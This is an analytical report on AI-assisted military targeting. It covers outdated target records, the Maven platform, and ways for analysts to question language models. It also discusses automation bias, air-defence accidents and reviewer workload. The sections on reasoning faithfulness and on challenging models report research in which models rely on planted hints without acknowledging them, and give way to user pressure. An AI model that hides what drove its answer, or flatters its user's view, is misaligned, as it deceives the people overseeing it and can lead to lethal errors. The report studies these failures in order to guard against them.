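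A date on the record would have helped analysts decide which sites to check first. If the target file had shown when somebody last confirmed the building's use, and from what evidence, analysts could easily have seen how old the information was. A rule could then have blocked approval until an analyst checked again. The date has to come from fresh evidence, since copying an old entry into a new database can make it look recent.

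The analyst's 2019 note offered the easiest chance to catch the error, because somebody had already done the work. The correction was not carried over because the two systems were not connected and, apparently, nobody was responsible for moving it from one to the other.

### Changes at Central Command

Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

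These changes address the right problem. Public information is particularly valuable because it can contradict a military database, while software that only rereads the database will tend to repeat its errors. The stronger refresh rules may matter even more than the software if they require new evidence for every target and still apply when commanders want to strike quickly. CNN's sources described a campaign in which officials had bypassed this kind of re-verification.

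One remaining weakness is that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases by itself. This limit is sensible because an automatic correction could also be wrong, and could remove a real military site or label a civilian one as military. But it means a person must act on every warning. If an analyst dismisses a target in Maven and nobody updates the database, the old label can return in the next target list, much as it survived the note in 2019.

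Central Command could test the new system on sites whose current use it has already confirmed, including former bases that are now schools, clinics or housing. It should count how many outdated records Maven flags and how many accurate ones it flags by mistake. It should also measure how long each correction takes to reach the database, and check whether every copy of the old record is corrected too.

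## Questioning a language model about its findings

Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, now summarise intelligence, rank items and draft plans for US military staff. A well-written summary can pass an outdated record to an operator as easily as a database can. Unlike an image detector, a language model can answer questions about its output. An operator can ask why it described a site as military and get a clear reply within seconds, but that reply comes from the same model and may repeat any mistake in the original output.

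### What language models do in military decision support

According to CSIS, the Maven platform has one tool that answers questions about documents users upload and another that lets units build assistants with access to their own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of image detections. A detector's false alarms can therefore reach an analyst as a written statement about enemy activity, without the boxes and scores that might have made the analyst cautious.

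These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until 2026. The Pentagon dropped it after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". BBC News Mundo also covered the change in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

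Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The people who build an application choose its model. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for such tools, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

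Two assistants on one platform may therefore run on different models, and what staff learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to its replacements. Every answer should show the name and version of the model that produced it. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but neither comparison shows which model makes fewer errors.

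*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system that converses in ordinary language encourages operators to treat it as a human companion and to give it tasks nobody has tested it on. Unlike a vehicle detector, which can only draw boxes around vehicles, a language model tested on summarising reports will also produce a strike plan if someone asks for one.

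### Why an explanation is another output

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, calculating probabilities for the next piece from all the text so far. When an operator asks "why?", her question and the earlier answer become part of that text, and the model continues it plausibly. Nothing in this process ensures that the new sentences describe the calculation that produced the first answer, so the explanation, like a heat map, can be plausible without being faithful to that calculation.

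One practical advantage of a written explanation over a heat map is that it can name a document, a date or a place that the operator can look up. By Fok and Weld's standard, the best questions lead the operator to something outside the model that she can check.

### Questions that lead back to the evidence

A detector might mark a flatbed truck carrying a water tank as a missile launcher. An analyst could then upload 40 documents about the area and ask a language model what the vehicle is. The model's output might be that the truck is probably a launcher because the site is an active missile depot, with a citation to a site record.

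She first asks for the source passage and opens the original document, since any quotation in the model's reply is also generated text. The record exists and lists the site as a missile depot, but nothing in it supports the word "active", which the model added.

One of the two faults this check catches is a citation to a document that doesn't exist. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point described this as a known problem with early ChatGPT. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced for short literature reviews were invented, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Software that retrieves documents from a fixed collection can largely prevent such citations by rejecting any reference that isn't in the collection.

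The other fault, citing a real document that does not support the claim, is harder to prevent. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four search engines that write their own answers and found that about a quarter of citations did not fully support the sentence they accompanied. A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. These figures come from public tools and older models, so they are not estimates for Maven, but they show why the analyst has to read the cited passage as well as confirm that it exists.

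She next asks the model for the date. It replies "March 2026", which is when a clerk copied the record into a new database, but the entry is based on a satellite picture from 2017. She should therefore ask separately when the site was last observed and when the file was last edited, and confirm both dates in the original. If the file has no observation date, the model may give the edit date instead.

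She then asks what would change the conclusion. The model lists signs of civilian use, such as a business registered at the address. The list is a useful guide for her search, which finds that a water company registered there in 2022. It is less reliable as a description of the model, because it is only a prediction of how the model would respond to new evidence. To test the model's response directly, she removes the site record and asks the original question again. The answer is now "flatbed truck with a cylindrical load, type unclear", so the first answer depended on the record. Like painting out a shadow in an image, this test shows what affected the output without relying on the model's account of itself.

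The analyst can check for omissions by asking the model to argue the opposite. Omissions are easy to overlook in a summary, just as missed objects are in an image. When she asks for the best case that the truck is civilian, the model cites a water delivery contract in document 31, which its first answer left out. She should give weight to the contract but not to how persuasive the argument sounds, since a language model can write a fluent case for almost any position.

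Finally, she puts the same documents in a different order, rewords the question and runs it again in a new session. If the conclusion changes, something other than the evidence is affecting it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave GPT-3.5 twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model was right 76% of the time when that document came first, 54% when it was in the middle and 63% when it came last. With no documents, it was right 56% of the time. Newer models handle long inputs better, but the test takes little effort, so a unit can repeat it on whichever model it has.

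Answers can also vary when the input is identical, so the analyst needs several runs in each order before attributing a difference to the order. The test is especially suitable for ranked lists. If a site drops from second place to eighth after someone shuffles the input, the unit shouldn't use its rank to decide what to strike first. A stable answer proves less, because the model could give the same wrong answer in every order by relying on the outdated site record.

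### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an operator may be able to read it. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers plant a cue and look for it in the text:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a professor's suggestion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata.
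3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those chains of reasoning mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they rely on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty. When the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded exploiting a hint, it learned to use the hints but usually mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

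*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. When a hint drove an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate for a small Nemotron model was 61%, but which Nemotron versions the Pentagon uses is not public.

Of the hint types, metadata hints are the most similar to a label in a target database. Across the 12 models, 1,531 answers switched to match the metadata, and in about 30% of those cases, by the same measure, the reasoning did not acknowledge the metadata. An analyst reading that reasoning would see an argument about the evidence and no sign that a label had changed the answer.

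The figures depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 answers. A search for fixed phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. The strictest method checked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, while the phrase search only checked whether the text mentioned it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The improvement from 25% in 2025 to 70% or more in 2026 may therefore be due as much to different models and judges as to real progress.

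Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Some developers show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an analyst should have the full text of the reasoning when a target is disputed.

Training may make a model's explanations less faithful to how it reached its answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. A developer can therefore improve a model's test scores while making its explanations less useful.

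Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that reasoning can still be valuable for monitoring even if it isn't fully faithful. Their argument holds better for influences the reasoning mentions than for those it omits. Suppose an old label drives 30 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the label only when it mattered. If the reasoning mentions it in 70% of those 30 cases, the analyst can identify 21 of them, and 9 of the remaining 79 answers (11%) still depend on the label. If the reasoning mentions it in only 25% of those cases, about 24% of the remaining answers depend on the label, not much lower than the 30% she started with. She therefore has good reason to check the label when the reasoning mentions it, but should not be much reassured when it doesn't.

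### Models that give way under challenge

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to test a language model's answer, though an officer might test a human analyst this way. Models tend to back down when challenged, partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models after they had answered classification questions. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17%.

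Challenging a model does not always make its answers worse. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) disputed answers that three later models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models moved to a right answer in 44% of cases and to a wrong one in 15%. The researchers could tell which changes were improvements because they knew the right answers, but an analyst looking at an unidentified truck does not know the right answer.

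Developers have since replaced all of these models, but newer ones can still follow a wrong suggestion. Each of the 12 models Young tested answered 498 questions with a hint that appealed to someone else's opinion. In 2,034 of the 5,976 runs, about a third, the model switched from its original answer to the wrong one in the hint.

If a model often changes its answers when challenged, the fact that it keeps one isn't strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a unit's own tests show that its model keeps 60% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones when an analyst objects. An answer that was 70% likely to be right before the challenge is 76% likely to be right if the model keeps it, a much smaller increase than most people would infer from a confident "yes".

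An analyst should avoid revealing which answer she expects. "Isn't that a water truck?" and "Confirm that this is a launcher" both invite agreement. She could open a new session and ask whether the documents better fit a water truck or a launcher, then swap the order of the two and ask again. If the model changes its answer, she should check whether the reply contains a new fact or a corrected date. An apology without new evidence gives her no reason to prefer the second answer.

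### When a second model is a useful check

The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so an operator could ask another company's model to review the first one's answer. As with two sensors, the value of this depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose the first model makes 1,000 claims that are either true or false, 100 of them wrong, and the second model would also be wrong about 100:

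| Claims that both models get wrong | Claims they agree on | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 820 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 1,000 | 10% |

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match one time in three. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and that models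 acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

A second model from a rival company therefore gives less protection than it seems to, and almost none if both models read the same outdated site record. Human reports may not be independent either. One US official told Vincent that staff are not allowed to bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. If two analysts use the same model to prepare their reports on a site, their agreement may come from the model.

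A second model is most useful for a narrow task with a checkable result. The analyst could give it the claim "this is an active missile depot" and the cited passage, but not the first model's reasoning, and ask whether the passage supports every word. It might well flag "active" as unsupported. She could also have it search the other 39 documents for anything that contradicts the claim, then open whatever it finds. These checks catch misquotations and omissions, which can be found without knowing the truth about the site.

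Asking a model in general terms whether the first answer is sound is less dependable. Young found that Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts matched those of the phrase search and model panel on only 73% of answers, and on 56.5% when the hint appealed to someone's opinion. When two models disagree, an operator has reason to read the evidence herself, but she can't settle the disagreement by asking a third model.

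### Plans have no single right answer

These questions work best when there is a fact to find. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle. The operator may be unsure at the time, but someone can in principle go and look, and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. Judging a plan is a mystery, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have relied on a false pattern in the data.

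Nobody can observe what would have happened under the plans a commander rejected. Even a large record of past operations would leave some uncertainty about what an enemy will choose to do next. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin. After enough tosses, an observer can be sure that heads comes up half the time but still can't predict the next toss. They add that few models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

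Pfaff's distinction is less sharp in practice. Armed forces often never learn what they hit, so some identifications stay unverified, while some forecasts are easy to score. If a model gives a 70% chance that a convoy will cross a certain bridge by noon, a unit can watch the bridge, and after a few hundred such forecasts it would know whether they are calibrated. This only works if the forecasts are specific. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who heard from an oracle that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, but the prophecy would have looked correct whichever side lost.

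The Modern War Institute commentary suggests that staff reduce the risk of an opaque plan by questioning it and developing it together with the machine. To do this well, they need to separate the plan's factual claims from its judgements. Suppose a model recommends striking the supposed depot first because its launchers could move within six hours. Staff can check whether there are launchers, how old the site record is, and how long a launcher takes to pack up. They can't look up whether the enemy intends to move, or whether this target matters more than a bridge. Each entry in a ranked target list also combines a claim about what is there with a judgement about its importance.

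For the model's judgements, staff can ask it for two or three different plans, the assumptions behind each, and the first sign that each assumption is failing. If the depot plan assumes that the launchers will leave by the north road, a drone can watch that road, and the commander can decide beforehand what to do if nothing appears. Pfaff similarly wants commanders to judge people and machines together by how well they revise their understanding of the situation as events unfold.

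A model's tendency to adopt its user's view is especially harmful when staff are choosing between plans, because later events may never expose it. If a commander tells the model he favours an early strike, it may produce arguments for one, and the staff may mistake its agreement for a second opinion. They should ask for alternatives before anyone tells the model which plan the commander prefers.

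## Human review, over-reliance and time

All of these checks depend on a person who will reject the machine's answer when it is wrong. In experiments, people often abandon correct answers because a machine disagrees with them. Accidents with air-defence systems show that crews can also make the wrong decision when the machine is right. Review gets harder as errors become rarer and reviewers have less time for each decision. Both tend to happen when a military adopts a better detector and uses it to strike faster.

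### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people follow worthless advice. In their first experiment, 135 students played the operators of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

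The robot introduced itself as fallible. It agreed with the student in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right. A second experiment used the same task online with 423 American adults.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

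Participants' confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A label on the screen that matches an analyst's own judgement may give her the same false reassurance.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants who saw only a text box with the machine's answer during the task changed their own answer in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for those with the humanlike robot.

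The task was very artificial, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. The symbols disappeared before the robot spoke, so participants had nothing to check, whereas an analyst can look at the picture again. Participants also never found out whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who is 55% sure of a memory and assumes the robot is right 70% of the time should change their answer when it disagrees. The experiment therefore shows how much competence people assume in a machine they know nothing about, but not that they ignored evidence against it.

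The only clue that the robot was guessing was how often it agreed with the person. A person who is right 72% of the time would agree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 68% of rounds, but this robot agreed in only 50%. Over 12 rounds, that means six agreements instead of eight, which nobody would notice. A targeting unit that reviews hundreds of detections a week could notice the difference, provided its analysts record their own judgements before they see the machine's.

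### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a survey to test how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to recommendations they could check themselves. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the survey described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were randomly correct or incorrect.

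People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of first answers, so if hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the advice supported, people switched in roughly 46% of the rounds where it disagreed with them. That is slightly lower than in the drone experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People in the middle of the index were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% at the bottom and 16% at the top.

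These rates do not measure over-reliance directly, because most participants were poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an algorithm that has had "extensive testing".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison, they took 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched less often, but the paper gives two different sets of rates:

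| Share of rounds in which people switched | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Text accompanying a chart | 11.6% | 6.5% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. In both groups the second figure is about half the first, as it would be if the chart showed only switches that followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with advice. On either measure, the cadets switched about 40% less often than the public.

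The paper reports that the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9.0% of the easier rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, according to the paper's statistical model.

The figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, are less reliable. According to the paper, both groups did this in about 45% of rounds, so algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the calculation seems to include every easier round with an algorithm, because its totals of 1,592 and 516 almost exactly match the number of such rounds the design would produce. If so, the 45% includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a correct first answer, leaving nothing to reject, and the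 true rate of aversion could be much lower.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets took testing into account. By the chart's measure, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public made almost no distinction, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Operators should pay attention to test records, although in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

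### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of advice, but they concede that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, so they had less reason to change their answers. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public sample.

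It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched on an algorithm's advice a little over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. At that rate, the cadets' 25-point advantage would reduce switching by about 2 points, compared with the 9-point gap between the groups.

However, five questions with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill. Practice scores in the survey varied only slightly more than coin tosses would have, so many people with perfect scores were lucky. A rough correction for luck makes the effect of real skill about five times larger, enough to explain nearly the whole gap. The correction goes too far if people stuck to their answers because they had seen a good score, whether or not it reflected skill. Skill could therefore account for anything from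 a fifth of the gap to almost all of it. The cadets still did better in the paper's model, which adjusts for practice scores, but that adjustment relies on the same five questions.

The three years between the surveys are another problem. The public answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. They are right about identifying aircraft, but the experiment also measures trust in the adviser. Horowitz and Kahn found that, above the middle of their index of AI background, people with more background switch their answers less. A public sample from 2025 would have shown how much of the gap was due to the passage of time.

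Even if the training works, most people who review detections haven't had it. Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

None of these participants was an experienced analyst looking at familiar kinds of images. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but with wrong suggestions even the most experienced radiologists misgraded many mammograms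 they would probably have graded correctly alone.

### Two air-defence disasters with opposite errors

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

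John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on how its crews had used the system, describes both cases in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In the first, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

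This safeguard failed within days. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18 instead. The officer either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure.

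The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and ran the system largely automatically. That made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It mistakenly engaged two of those flights, an error rate of only 0.005%. Yet because enemy missiles were so rare, these mistakes made up two of Patriot's eleven engagements. Crews who thought the system was almost never wrong therefore badly underestimated the risk of error when it was ready to fire.

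The Navy took a different approach with Aegis, a ship-based system with similar automatic functions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two services and shows that Navy training put more weight on human judgement and had several sailors work on identifying each contact. Even so, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The Aegis data correctly showed the airliner flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread it and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them at high speed. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Navy investigators, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian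 Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. The captain therefore based the final decision on his crew's summary, which no longer contained the correct reading.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected a correct identification. This seems too strong, because a crew has to notice a machine's answer before rejecting it, and the inquiry's findings suggest that this crew thought the data supported their view. Urging the crew to trust Aegis would probably not have helped, but a clear sign that the aircraft was climbing might have. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and to give operators psychological testing.

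Some specialists think that accounts like these focus too much on the crews. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, to how armed forces buy and develop software. Its clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer gradually lost precision in tracking missiles when crews ran it for long periods. Operators could not have seen this error on the screen, but specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch. They did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

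Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Patriot's automatic mode supports this, since it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. But the 2003 crews' training was also short and consisted mostly of drills, which the Army could have changed without altering any software.

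### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are bad at spotting things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when fewer pictures contained one:

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
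|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When nearly every picture is empty, people answer "nothing there" sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that some of these misses were hasty keypresses, which people fixed when they could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in several further experiments that the effect was hard to remove. It also affects professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same set in a session where half the cases were cancers.

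Reviewers who search the rest of an image for vehicles that the detector missed look mostly at empty ground. If they check the detector's boxes, wrong boxes are rarer the more precise the detector is. In a review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

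A better detector can still leave fewer mistakes on the target list. In the last column of the table, the number of missed tools falls from 35 to 3 even though people overlook a much larger share of them. But relying on old figures for how many errors reviewers catch is dangerous. If reviewers caught 80% of false alarms when half the boxes were wrong, a commander should not assume they will catch 80% when one box in a hundred is wrong.

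Long stretches without an error also make people less vigilant. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's organisation how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can do this reliably and that systems should not depend on it.

### How many minutes each target gets

The pace of strikes limits how long people can spend reviewing each target. US Central Command has not published how many people reviewed its targets in Iran, so the numbers here are illustrative. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they have 14,400 minutes between them each day. With 1,000 targets a day, that leaves 14.4 person-minutes per target, or 7.2 minutes per reviewer if two people review each one.

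Breaks, handovers and meetings also reduce the time for review. If they take a quarter of each shift, 10.8 minutes remain for each target. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If they have to look at 3,000 candidates to find 1,000 valid targets, they have less than 5 minutes for each candidate, even without breaks. That is too short for a ten-minute comparison of old and new satellite pictures, the kind of check that could have exposed the outdated record on the school in Minab.

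A unit can use its review time better by spending more of it on the targets that most need checking. With 240 hours for 1,000 targets, reviewers who spend 5 minutes on each of 800 straightforward ones have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. Low confidence scores alone are a poor way to choose those 200, since a detector can give a high score to a building that has become a school. The unit should also consider the age of the record and whether civilians are nearby.

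The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army had approved wide use of Lavender's output early in the war, after a manual check of a sample found about 90% of the names were right. The system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and reviewers often checked little more than whether the target was a man.

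The Israeli military denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

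That explanation does not show how long the reviews took. The confidence threshold determines which names reach a reviewer, and the length of the review affects how many wrong names she misses. Commanders could have set a low threshold and also allowed very little time. The officer's testimony is direct but may describe only one unit during one period, and there are no public logs of review times to check it or the military's denial against.

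If the 90% figure was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, and the sample check could not identify them. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes per name. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could finish the longer review in 26 days. In a war that lasted many months, a shortage of reviewers alone would therefore not have forced anyone to decide in seconds.

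### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, but the evidence for this is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people planning healthy meals accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it, though they liked these designs least. However, people in the drone and aircraft experiments also answered before they received any advice, and many changed their answers anyway.

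Having a reviewer answer before she sees the detector's output is more useful if her answer affects what happens next. Software could record that answer and prevent her from simply replacing it. If she disagreed with the detector, the case would go to another analyst, or she would have to cite new evidence to change her answer.

Reviewers cannot search whole satellite scenes without the detector's help. A unit could instead show them a small picture of each marked object without its label or score, mixed with pictures of similar places that the detector did not mark. Reviewers would write down what they see before the label appears. This takes more time because they also have to look at the unmarked places, but it gives the unit an independent judgement and a regular sample of what the detector misses.

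### A second reader

A second reviewer helps most if she does not know what the first one decided. In the launcher example, review by one analyst left about 40 correct and 40 false detections, a precision of 50%. If a target needs the approval of two such reviewers, the result depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Second reviewer | Launchers kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
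| Makes independent errors | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| Repeats half of the first reviewer's false approvals | 36 | 20 | 65% |
| Always agrees with the first reviewer | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The last row describes a reviewer who only adds a signature. Hiding the first decision makes this less likely, but two people who look at the same blurred picture can still make the same mistake. Giving the second reviewer a different image or the site's history may be better.

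Two independent reviewers also miss 9 of the 45 real launchers, while one misses 4 or 5. Using two reviewers requires either twice the staff or half the time for each review. When a possible launcher threatens a city, a commander may decide that a second review takes too long. The case for skipping it is much weaker when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

### Planted errors

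Airports insert artificial images of weapons into baggage X-rays to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. Targeting units could do the same with detections known to be wrong. Experiments give this some support. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again.

Planted errors also let commanders measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, which they otherwise would not know. If 20 of 1,000 daily detections are planted errors, each of 20 reviewers sees about one a day. After 30 days, a reviewer who has accepted 9 of 30 has a measured failure rate of 30%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. For the whole team, 180 accepted out of 600 would put the rate between 26% and 34%. The team estimate is precise enough to compare two displays or two shift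 lengths, but the individual estimates are too imprecise to rank reviewers.

The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes. A former barracks that is now a clinic would test whether reviewers check the record, but a box on an empty field would show only whether they are paying attention. The software must also remove every planted case before it can reach a strike order, and that safeguard needs its own testing.

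### Warnings and training

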